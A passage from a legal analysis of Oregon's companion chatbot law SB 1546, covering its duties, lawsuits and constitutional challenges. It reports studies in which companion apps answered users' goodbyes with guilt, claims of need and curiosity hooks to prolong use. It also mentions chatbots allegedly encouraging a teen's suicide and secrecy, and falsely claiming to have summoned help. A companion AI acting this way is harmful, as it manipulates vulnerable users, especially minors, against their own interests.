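| Rewards meant to prolong use | Take reasonable measures to prevent them |
| Guilt-inducing replies to a goodbye | Take reasonable measures to prevent them |
| False statements about the companion | Take reasonable measures to prevent them |

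An operator breaks the law if a bug stops a break reminder from appearing, however careful it was, but probably doesn't if a companion flirts with a minor once despite good safeguards. The duty to show reminders is also stricter than the duty concerning sexually explicit images. The difference makes sense because ordinary software can show a message on schedule, while no company can fully predict what a language model will write or draw.

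The Act does not define "reasonable measures". They would probably include setting rules for how the companion responds to minors, filtering its replies, and testing it with simulated teenage users before release. The operator should also monitor complaints. If it learned that its companion regularly sent messages pleading with teenagers to stay and did nothing, it would be hard to call its measures reasonable.

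The introduced bill provided that an operator "may not cause" a companion to use rewards, guilt or false statements. The Senate changed this to "reasonable measures to prevent" them, which made the duty easier to meet but also extended it to more cases. Under the first wording, an operator could have argued that the model had learned to make users feel guilty from its training, not from the operator's instructions. The final wording requires the operator to take reasonable steps against the behavior whatever the cause.

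Connecticut's law is stricter. According to Tobey and colleagues, it forbids companies from offering minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions.

### Claims to be human or sentient

The first example in paragraph (a) is an explicit claim that the companion is sentient or human, such as "I'm a real girl from Salem". "I was so happy when you logged in" does not clearly fit this example, because it only implies that the companion has feelings. Adam's Law also covers claims to be "capable of emotion".

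In role-play, a companion playing Juliet may say that she is 13 and lives in Verona. This is a claim about the character, not the software, and a court would probably allow it if the user had asked for the scene and knew it was role-play. A court would probably not allow the companion to say yes if the user stopped the scene to ask whether a real person was typing.

### Simulated emotional dependence

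An operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent the companion from making statements that simulate emotional dependence on the user, such as "I can't get through the day without you". This duty does not cover messages that encourage the user to depend on the companion.

This gap is significant because McLean's main concern was the child's attachment. A message such as "You don't need those friends when you have me" could isolate a teenager without expressing any need by the companion. Washington's law covers messages that promote isolation or exclusive reliance on the chatbot, and Adam's Law covers encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

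Washington also restricts encouraging minors to keep things from their parents or other trusted adults. Oregon has no equivalent, although Reynolds cited the allegation that ChatGPT encouraged Adam Raine to keep secrets as a reason for her bill. If a companion encouraged a minor to hide suicidal thoughts, a family in Oregon could argue that it had encouraged suicide. The family would have a weaker case if the secret was an eating disorder or a relationship with an adult.

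### Romance and sexual innuendo

The remaining examples in paragraph (a) are statements that simulate romantic interest, sexual innuendo, and role-play of romantic relationships between adults and minors. The rule on role-play applies regardless of who plays which part, so it would also cover a 16-year-old user playing an adult while the companion plays a child.

The Act leaves unclear how these examples relate to the main rule. Paragraph (a) requires measures against statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe they are interacting with a human, "including" the listed examples. A companion that tells a 15-year-old, "I'm only software, but I'm in love with you", is simulating romantic interest, but no reasonable person would take it for a human. An operator could therefore argue that the Act permits the statement.

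If romance counted only when it fooled someone, the rule would rarely apply. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said in an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that very few users don't know they are talking to a chatbot. Oregon's required disclosures to minors would make that mistake even rarer. An operator that gave those disclosures could then let its companion chatbot pursue a romance with a child.

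The list suggests that legislators wanted to cover every example in it. A companion that says "I am a sentient AI" explicitly claims to be sentient but also admits that it is not human. If each example also had to deceive someone, that statement would fall outside the main rule, yet the Act lists it. Under Oregon's general statute on interpretation, judges must give effect to every part of a law where possible. A judge could reasonably conclude that legislators meant these kinds of statements to count whether or not they deceive anyone.

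The operator could still rely on the ordinary meaning of "including", since examples normally belong to the category they illustrate. Gluck expects the restrictions on relationships to raise significant questions of interpretation. The broader reading fits the Act's purpose better, but legislators could have avoided the problem by listing romance as a separate restriction. Adam's Law does this with the phrase "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child".

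### Sexually explicit images and suggestions

A separate duty covers images of sexually explicit conduct, and messages that suggest or state that the minor should engage in it. The Act uses the definition of such conduct in Oregon's criminal statutes. The duty applies to the whole platform, so an operator can't avoid it by putting an image generator on a different page from the chat.

Oregon's rule uses the word "suggest," which makes it broader than SB 243, which covers only "directly stating" that a minor should engage in sexual conduct. Oregon's rule would cover a companion that urged a 15-year-old to find out what sex was like, even without a direct instruction. It would not cover a factual answer about contraception, which does not suggest that the user should have sex.

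The duty does not mention explicit writing. A companion could describe sex between two fictional adults without producing an image or suggesting that the user do anything. Whether the operator had to prevent this would then depend on paragraph (a), which mentions "sexual innuendo" but not explicit text. A court would probably reject the argument that paragraph (a) covers hints but not full descriptions, but it would also have to decide whether the paragraph applies only to text that makes the companion seem human. Washington's law avoids both problems by covering "sexually explicit content or suggestive dialogue".

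### Rewards, praise and daily streaks

An operator must take reasonable measures to prevent the companion from delivering a "system of rewards or affirmations" meant to reinforce behavior or maximize the time a minor spends with it. The rule covers rewards given on a fixed schedule as well as those given on a variable one, where the user cannot predict which action will bring a reward, as with a slot machine.

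Ordinary praise should be lawful. If a teenager reports passing an exam and the companion replies "Well done, you worked hard for that", the reply is an affirmation, but a single response to good news is not a system. It would be different if the company had trained the companion to praise users whenever they seem about to lose interest. The praise might be worded the same way in both cases, so a plaintiff would need evidence of the company's purpose. Strong evidence would be a test in which the company compared different amounts of praise and kept the version that produced the longest chats.

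Daily streaks are much more likely to break the rule. Suppose a companion awards a badge for every seven days in a row that a user talks to it, and resets the count after a missed day. This is a system of rewards clearly meant to bring the user back. The Act covers rewards that reinforce behavior as well as rewards that maximize time, and returning every day is a behavior. The badge could therefore break the rule even if a two-minute chat is enough to keep the streak.

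That part of the rule is broad enough to cover useful features. A companion that gave a teenager a star each time they took a walk or finished their homework would be reinforcing behavior, even if it shortened the chats. A court could avoid this result by reading "behavior" to mean use of the companion, since the rest of the rule is about prolonging use. An operator that wants to be safe could leave out the stars and just congratulate the user.

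Washington and Adam's Law address praise more directly than Oregon does. Washington restricts "excessive praise" designed to foster attachment or prolong use, while Adam's Law restricts flattery disproportionate to the context, regardless of its purpose. A companion that called every poem a masterpiece would be easier to challenge under Adam's Law than under Oregon's law.

### False statements about the companion

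The Act also requires operators to take reasonable measures against material misrepresentations about the companion's identity, capabilities or training data, or about whether its output is artificial. A misrepresentation is usually material if it could affect what a person decides to do. For example, a companion that claims to be a licensed psychologist might persuade a teenager not to see a real one, while one that claims to be a 300-year-old vampire in a story the user asked for is unlikely to mislead anyone about anything important.

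False claims about capabilities can be dangerous in a crisis. If a companion chatbot tells a minor that it has called for help when it cannot contact anyone, the minor may wait for help that isn't coming.

The rule applies even when the user asks no questions, but direct questions will probably cause the most trouble. Language models often give confident, false answers about how they work because they have no reliable access to the details of their training. An operator can reduce the problem by giving the companion accurate facts about itself and instructing it to say when it doesn't have the answer. A teenager who asks whether the company trains its models on their chats should then get a correct answer or a link to one.

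### Replies to a goodbye

When a minor indicates that they want to end a conversation, use the companion less or delete their account, the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent messages that simulate distress, loneliness or abandonment, and other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy.

If a 15-year-old types "I have to go to bed", the chatbot may reply, "Good night, and good luck with your test tomorrow." It should not reply, "Please don't go. I get so lonely when you leave me."

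The restriction on distress covers only "unsolicited" messages. If the user asks "Will you miss me?", an operator could argue that the user solicited a sad answer. But a reply like "I'll be miserable until you come back" would still simulate emotional dependence, which paragraph (a) restricts separately.

The rule should not deter operators from letting a companion chatbot respond when a user's goodbye sounds suicidal. Asking whether the user is safe does not arouse guilt, and the operator's protocol must cover such messages anyway. A reply saying that the user's death would hurt the chatbot would be much harder to defend.

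The rule applies only to responses to a user who wants to leave or cut down, so it probably doesn't cover a "Can't sleep?" notification sent hours later. Oregon has no general rule on notifications, whereas Washington restricts prompts to return for emotional support and Adam's Law requires push notifications to be off by default for children.

### How common manipulative farewells are

McLean showed legislators examples from the main study of this behavior, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). The researchers tested six popular companion apps. In each conversation, a language model playing the user exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app and classified them.

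| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31%. Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave without pressure. The companions were answering simulated users, although the abstract describes the goodbyes as "real". Companies may also have changed their apps since 2025.

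De Freitas and colleagues also examined real conversations with three chatbots, including Flourish, and found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of them, depending on the chatbot. Oregon's rule cannot help a teenager who closes the app without saying goodbye. The share with a farewell rose above half in the longest conversations, so the rule may matter most for heavy users.

### Whether the tactics keep people talking

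To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned each person to get a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

This table shows the results alongside the share of manipulative replies in the app test that used each tactic. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic. The last column shows how Oregon's goodbye rule applies to each tactic.

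| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies | Average time spent afterwards | Covered by Oregon's goodbye rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | No |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds | Yes |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | Possibly, as an appeal to guilt |
| Presses the user to answer | 20% | 55 seconds | Possibly, as an appeal to guilt |
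| Pretends to hold the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | Probably not |
| Hints that the user will miss something | 16% | 98 seconds | Probably not |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | No |

The most effective reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". People who received it sent an average of 3.6 more messages, compared with 0.23 after a neutral farewell, but it kept them talking for only about 80 seconds longer.

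A reply that promises a secret or a selfie if the user stays works through curiosity, while Oregon's rule covers distress, guilt and sympathy. A plaintiff could argue that a companion that regularly makes such promises is delivering a system of rewards. If that argument failed, the most effective tactic in the study would be lawful in Oregon. Washington and Adam's Law both restrict discouraging minors from taking breaks, which describes the tactic better.

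Guilt did not explain any of the extra time or messages in the experiment. The researchers had doubted that it would, because people seldom feel guilty towards someone they have known for 15 minutes. A teenager who has talked to the same companion for months might feel much guiltier. Participants didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves, either. Curiosity and anger explained more of the effect, though anger led people to write more without staying longer. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

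A follow-up experiment suggests that companies already have a reason to avoid the most obvious appeals. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 adults a short exchange from a fictional app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the companion claimed to need the user, and 43 after it appealed to the user's curiosity. Oregon's rule is clearest about claims of need, which made adults more inclined to quit, and probably doesn't cover appeals to curiosity, which did not.

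People may be able to learn to resist appeals to curiosity. These appeals had less effect on people who recognized an intent to manipulate them, according to an HBS AI Institute announcement (2026). But De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at noticing this tactic, and suggested that regulators may want to decide which imperceptible tactics are acceptable.

None of the experiments included minors. The participants' average age was between 42 and 46, and each person had at most one conversation with the companion. In one experiment, the appeal to curiosity worked as well after five minutes as after 15, but neither is much like a relationship that lasts months. McLean argued that adolescents are more sensitive to social rewards and less able to regulate themselves, which would make the tactics more effective on them. That is plausible, but the researchers list adolescents as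 a subject for future work. The study is good evidence that popular companions used these tactics in 2025 and that the tactics delayed adults slightly, but it cannot show how long they would delay a 14-year-old or whether a delay would do harm.

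## Lawsuits by users and challenges to the law

SB 1546 sets no fines and names no regulator, so an operator that breaks it mainly risks a lawsuit. Under the Oregon Legislature's final text, an individual can sue in an Oregon court if a violation caused them an "ascertainable loss" of money or property, or some other "injury in fact".

### Who can sue

The plaintiff must be a person, not a company, but does not have to be a user. This matters most to parents who did not use the chatbot themselves. The bill's text has given the right to sue to "an individual" from the start, although the editor's summary printed with the introduced version said "a user".

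"Ascertainable loss" comes from Oregon's main consumer protection law, the Unlawful Trade Practices Act. A plaintiff who asks only for the minimum sum under that law does not have to prove the amount of the loss, according to a case note in Oregon.Public.Law's *Trade Practices and Antitrust Regulation*. "Injury in fact" comes from federal law on who may bring a case, where it means harm that is concrete and personal to the plaintiff. The trade practices law does not accept injury in fact as an alternative to ascertainable loss. *Unlawful Trade Practices Act (UTPA) in Oregon*, a state Department of Justice presentation by Wu, lists ascertainable loss as a requirement of every private suit. Because SB 1546 accepts either one, people whose harm is not financial can sue under it.

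Suppose a companion chatbot encouraged a 15-year-old to kill himself, and he did. His mother has lost her son and paid for a funeral, so she should have little trouble showing that she herself was harmed. She could also bring a wrongful death claim through his estate, because the Act leaves other legal remedies in place.

She would have difficulty proving causation. If the companion had urged her son towards suicide for weeks, the messages would be strong evidence. But if the only violation was a missing referral to 988, the operator would argue that few people follow such referrals and that one more would have changed nothing. The Raines and OpenAI are already arguing about causation under other laws, and SB 1546 does not make it easier to prove.

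A distressed user has a simpler case if she has treatment bills. If a companion chatbot sends a 16-year-old messages every night pleading with her not to leave, and she then needs therapy, she has lost money and suffered distress. Without treatment, she would have to rely on other evidence, such as missed school or her own testimony. An adult who received the same messages would have no claim under the Act, because the rule on guilt-inducing farewells protects only minors.

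A user whose only complaint is that the operator failed to give a required notice will probably lose. If a 17-year-old chats for three hours without getting a break reminder and is not harmed, the operator has broken the law but injured no one. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people with errors in their credit files had no concrete injury if the company had never sent those files to anyone. Oregon judges do not have to follow that case, but the state's legislators chose the same phrase that the Court was interpreting.

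A paying subscriber could argue that they lost money by buying a service without the protections the law requires. The Oregon Court of Appeals has held that customers who paid an improperly disclosed fee did not need to show they had relied on the missing disclosure. But that fee was itself illegal, unlike a subscription price.

### What a plaintiff can recover

A successful plaintiff receives either their actual damages or $1,000 for each violation, whichever is greater. Suppose a teenager has $2,500 in actual losses and proves that the chatbot missed eight break reminders, which implies at least 24 hours of conversation. If each missed reminder counts as a violation, the teenager would receive $8,000.

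| How the court counts | Statutory damages | Plaintiff recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Each missed reminder is a violation | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| One violation per day, over four days | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| All eight are a single violation | $1,000 | $2,500 |

The Act does not specify how to count violations. The words "for each violation" favor the teenager, since the operator failed to give a reminder eight times. The operator could answer that one software bug caused all eight failures. It could also object that counting every missed reminder can produce large awards for small losses. A teenager who used a companion for two hours a day would be due about 243 reminders in a year, so an operator that never sent any would owe her about $243,000.

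A court might avoid such sums by counting only the violations that contributed to the injury. The Act gives the right to sue to people harmed by a violation, so this reading is reasonable, but the text does not clearly require it.

Violations of the suicide protocol requirement are even harder to count, because it is unclear whether one failed conversation breaches it. Troutman Pepper Locke suggests that a violation might occur each time someone uses a deficient companion, or several times in one conversation. Baker Botts calculates that if every message counted as a violation, one user's claim could reach tens of thousands of dollars.

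Illinois has already had this dispute over its biometric privacy law. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the state's supreme court held that a company committed a new violation each time it scanned a worker's fingerprint without proper consent. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. Illinois legislators changed the law the next year to allow each person only one recovery, a limit that SB 1546 does not include.

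The court can also issue an injunction, an order to stop or prevent the violation. If a child still uses the companion, an order to turn on the reminders may be worth more to the family than $1,000. The order would probably help other users too, since the operator would have little reason to fix the software for only one account.

A judge may, but need not, order the operator to pay a winning plaintiff's attorney fees and costs. The section has no similar provision for an operator that wins. Fees matter because few lawyers would take a $1,000 case for a share of the award.

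### Whether class actions could produce mass liability

In a class action, one or a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. The law firm Baker Botts warns that a class action under SB 1546 could reach tens of millions of dollars. It compares the Act to Illinois's biometric privacy law, which led to thousands of lawsuits and billions of dollars in settlements. The estimate is plausible, because at $1,000 per violation, 20,000 teenage subscribers who each proved one violation would be owed $20 million. If each proved eight, the total would be $160 million.

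Lagesen (2021) explains in the Oregon Court of Appeals opinion *Stewart v. Albertson's, Inc* that the state's class-action rule used to bar classes from recovering minimum sums set by statute. Legislators repealed the bar in 2009. The current rule, reproduced in Oregon.Public.Law's *ORCP 32*, has no such bar, so the law firms are right that a class could seek the $1,000.

SB 1546 doesn't limit statutory damages the way Oregon's trade practices law does. When legislators opened that law to class actions for statutory damages in 2009, a lobbyist for lenders objected that businesses would owe large sums for technical mistakes. Legislators responded by limiting those damages to classes that prove a reckless or knowing violation.

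| | SB 1546 | Unlawful Trade Practices Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm a private plaintiff must show | Loss of money or property, or other injury in fact | Loss of money or property |
| Fault a private plaintiff must show | None in general, though some duties require only reasonable measures | Willfulness, which includes ordinary negligence |
| Minimum damages | $1,000 for each violation | $200 |
| Minimum damages in a class action | No special rule | Only for reckless or knowing violations |
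| Punitive damages | Not mentioned | Available |
| Who can enforce it | Injured individuals | Injured people, the attorney general and district attorneys |

Oregon's Act requires harm that results from the violation, which makes the comparison with Illinois's biometric law misleading. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that people could sue over a violation of that law without showing any further harm. A judge deciding whether to allow a class action must consider whether the questions its members share outweigh their individual ones. Members would share the question of whether the operator sent reminders, but whether the lack of reminders hurt a particular teenager is an individual question. A claim that every subscriber overpaid would suit a class better than a claim for distress.

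The plaintiffs must also give the operator 30 days' notice before seeking damages for a class. The operator can then block the class claim by offering everyone an appropriate remedy and ending the violation. In the Albertson's case, Safeway admitted that it had inflated some meat prices during "buy one, get one free" promotions and offered to refund the difference. Lagesen held that a business can make such an offer even after the lawsuit has begun, but that Safeway's was inadequate because it left out the $200 minimum. An operator facing a class under SB 1546 would probably have to offer at least $1,000 per person to block the claim.

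An operator that lost a class action would not keep the damages that users failed to claim. Oregon's class-action rule sends at least half of that money to legal aid and the rest to purposes related to the case or its class.

Many operators have a stronger defense in their terms of service. Online companies often require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator one at a time, and federal law makes courts enforce most such agreements. SB 1546 does not forbid these agreements, but they are less effective against minors, who can usually cancel a contract, and against parents who never agreed to one. Operators based in other states can also move many large class actions to federal court, where every member who receives damages must have suffered a concrete injury.

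Operators could therefore be liable to many users at once, but this is far from automatic. The operator most at risk would be one that charged minors for a companion chatbot, ignored a duty toward all of them and had no enforceable arbitration clause.

### What the attorney general could do

Oregon's attorney general cannot sue under SB 1546 itself, but may be able to use the state's trade practices law against some of the same conduct. As attorney general, Rosenblum (2024) issued guidance, *What you should know about how Oregon’s laws may affect your company’s…*, that gives the example of a business that falsely presents its chatbot as human. Wu explains that state lawyers can seek court orders, restitution and civil penalties without proving that anyone lost money.

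The trade practices law applies only to the practices it lists, and SB 1546 did not add its own duties to the list. An operator with no suicide protocol has not necessarily misrepresented anything, but one that publishes a protocol and then ignores it probably has, because it has told customers that its service has a protection it lacks. The duty to publish the protocol may therefore give the state a way to enforce the promises in it.

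The attorney general could go further by adopting a rule that declares it unfair to offer a companion chatbot without a working protocol. The trade practices law forbids "unfair or deceptive conduct" in general terms, but Lagesen notes that nobody can sue under that provision until the attorney general has adopted a rule identifying the conduct. Operators would surely argue that legislators deliberately left enforcement to individuals.

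The attorney general might also be able to use the office's traditional power to sue on behalf of the state's residents, though this is less certain. Oregon.Public.Law's *ORS 646.775*, a section of the state's antitrust law, acknowledges this power but does not establish that it extends to damages under SB 1546, which go to the individual who suffered the harm.

### Arguments for and against private suits

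Reynolds told the radio programme in Frost's article that without lawsuits "these companies won't be held accountable". She argued that companies had failed to protect children because doing so was less profitable, so the law had to make that failure costly. Private suits can also go ahead when a state agency lacks the staff or the will to act, and they can force companies to hand over internal documents. Bride said on the same programme that documents from recent social media trials had shown companies putting profit ahead of children's safety.

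A fixed minimum sum strengthens this case. Oregon's courts have said the $200 minimum in the trade practices law is meant to encourage suits over losses too small to justify an ordinary lawsuit. But SB 1546's $1,000 minimum will not deter a large company unless many people sue or each person proves many violations. Reynolds herself called that week's jury awards against social media companies "pocket change". The deterrent she wanted therefore depends largely on class actions and on how courts count violations.

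The main argument against private suits is that they pressure companies to settle, as Troutman Pepper Locke warned. A regulator could publish guidance on the Act's undefined terms, warn a company that made an honest mistake, and save penalties for serious cases. A private plaintiff has no duty to do any of this, and the Act sets the same $1,000 in statutory damages for a missed reminder as for encouraging suicide.

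The requirement of harm partly answers this objection, since it should exclude people who only noticed a technical error. But if a companion has no protocol and nobody in Oregon has yet been harmed, there may be no one who can sue. For a law meant to prevent suicides, this is a more serious weakness than the danger of too many lawsuits. Letting the attorney general enforce the Act alongside individuals would have fixed it.

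Winning a lawsuit also does not guarantee payment. Character.AI, the company most closely associated with these cases, declared bankruptcy in October 2026. A bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against the company, and people with unpaid claims share whatever remains after lenders with collateral are paid. Someone with an $8,000 judgment would receive $800 if these claims were paid at ten cents on the dollar. Bride said the company she had been suing for almost five years over her son's death was also going bankrupt, and that she did not expect to have her day in court. SB 1546 does not require operators to carry insurance, so the small companies that may be most likely to lack good safeguards may also be the least able to pay.

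### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech and to force people to speak. SB 1546 does both by limiting what companions may say and requiring operators to provide notices and referrals.

Courts usually allow states to make businesses disclose plain facts about their products, such as that the user is talking to software or that 988 is the number for a crisis line. The advice to take a break is easier to challenge because it is a recommendation. It resembles the warnings that NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, is fighting in several states. NetChoice sued on November 13 over mental health messages that New York will require on social media (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). It has brought similar cases against California (Bilyk, 2026, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*) and Minnesota (Law360, *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles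 Sites, Says Tech Group*). A court has blocked a comparable measure in Colorado (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*).

Those labels link the companies' products to mental health problems, a link the companies dispute. Oregon's reminder contains no claim about harm, and operators can choose its wording, so it should be easier to defend than the labels. A broad ruling against the labels could still put it at risk.

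The restrictions on what a companion may say raise the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, the federal judge in the Setzer case declined to hold at that early stage that Character.AI's output was protected speech. The case settled before a higher court could consider the question. In August 2026, another federal judge refused to block California's law on addictive social media feeds for minors. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge considered personalized feeds a "mirror" of users' interests and not free speech. Because a companion writes sentences instead of ranking other people's posts, its operator has a better argument than a social media company that the output is speech.

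If a chatbot's output is speech, the weak evidence of harm becomes a legal problem for Oregon. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed that the games were correlated with aggression but not that they caused it. The research on companion chatbots and suicide has much the same limitation.

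Oregon could defend some of the law's restrictions more easily than others. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims, and a companion chatbot's claim to a customer that it is human should count as one. States also have more freedom to keep sexual material from minors, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites. The limits on simulated romance and emotional dependence are harder to defend because they apply to statements that may be neither false nor sexual.

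Rulings on other laws meant to protect minors online have been mixed:

- Virginia set a default limit of one hour a day on social media for children under 16. A federal judge blocked it in February 2026, according to Kalau (2026), in *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*.
- Nebraska required age checks and parental consent. A judge blocked both in June but let stand a requirement for a dashboard where parents can monitor a child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).
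- Ohio also restricts minors' use of social media. A federal appeals court ruled in the state's favor in June, in a decision that Masnick and Gellis' website Techdirt attacked as a "moral panic".

Oregon's Act has no time limit or age check, the features that judges blocked in Virginia and Nebraska. None of these three decisions binds Oregon courts.

An operator could also rely on the Oregon Constitution, whose free speech clause is in some ways stronger than the First Amendment. Since *State v. Robertson* (1982), Oregon courts have generally struck down laws aimed at the content of speech unless the laws fall within a historical exception, such as fraud. The courts are more willing to uphold laws aimed at a harmful effect. The state could more easily defend the ban on encouraging suicide on that basis than the ban on simulating romantic interest. If a court struck down one restriction, the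 others would probably survive, because Oregon law normally preserves the valid parts of a statute.

The Act may be difficult to challenge before someone sues under it. The trade group NetChoice usually sues the state official who would enforce a law, but no official enforces SB 1546. In 2021 the Supreme Court rejected most of an early challenge to a Texas abortion law that left enforcement to private individuals, because there were few officials a court could order to stop enforcing it. An Oregon operator may therefore have to wait until it is sued and raise its objections as a defense.

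Waiting to sue can also count against a company that challenges a law. A federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images while Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticized the judge for faulting xAI for taking almost three months to sue.

### Section 230

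Section 230, a federal law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people usually cannot sue a social media company over another user's post. The law also overrides conflicting state laws.

An operator could invoke Section 230 by arguing that a companion's replies come from others, because the model learned from other people's writing and responds to what the user types. The usual answer is that the company's own system composes the reply. Section 230 does not protect a service from liability for content it helped create, even in part. Ron Wyden, a U.S. senator from Oregon who co-wrote Section 230, has said that it does not cover generative AI output. His view does not bind judges, and the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

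The Section 230 defense is stronger for a platform where members design the characters. If a member creates a character instructed to encourage self-harm, the platform can argue that the harmful part came from the member, although the platform's own model still generated the messages. Section 230 offers even less help to an operator that fails to provide break reminders or publish its protocol, because those duties concern the operator's own conduct.

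In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers Oregon held that Section 230 barred Bride's claims that an anonymous messaging app was defectively designed, but not her claims that the company had broken its promise to unmask and ban bullies. The law therefore gave the company less protection than the "complete immunity" Bride said on the radio that it gives social media companies. By the same reasoning, an operator that publishes a protocol and fails to follow it may be liable for breaking its promise, even if a court treats its chatbot's words as someone else's.

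### The executive order and federal preemption

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law, but only through an act of Congress or a federal rule that Congress has authorized. A president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against what he considered excessive state regulation of AI. The presenter of the radio interview with Reynolds overstated the order's effect in telling her that it "actively blocks state regulation".

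The order instead used federal agencies to put pressure on states. It directed the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and it threatened some states' broadband funding. It also called for a proposal to Congress for a national AI law that would override state laws, except lawful protections for child safety.

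The order's exception for child safety covers only the proposal to Congress and does not stop the task force from suing. Wolffe described it more broadly in spring 2026, reporting that the federal government would not challenge states that regulate AI in the name of child safety. Much of SB 1546, including the whole suicide protocol, also protects adults, so a federal law that spared only child-safety rules might leave little of the Oregon law in force beyond operators' duties to minors.

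When asked whether a federal lawsuit worried her, Reynolds replied, "bring it on", and pointed out that some 30 states had a similar bill. The number of states with similar bills may make a lawsuit politically unattractive, but it is not a legal defense. Tobey and colleagues counted only twelve states that had passed such laws by September.

Without a federal statute to rely on, the task force could instead argue that Oregon unconstitutionally burdens interstate trade by making national companies redesign their products. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. Oregon's Act also treats local and outside companies alike, which helps the state.

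Congress could settle the matter by passing a law that expressly overrides or preserves state rules on chatbots. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that it had done so. There were also no prominent reports that the federal government or a company had sued to block any state's companion chatbot law, although three such laws were already in effect.
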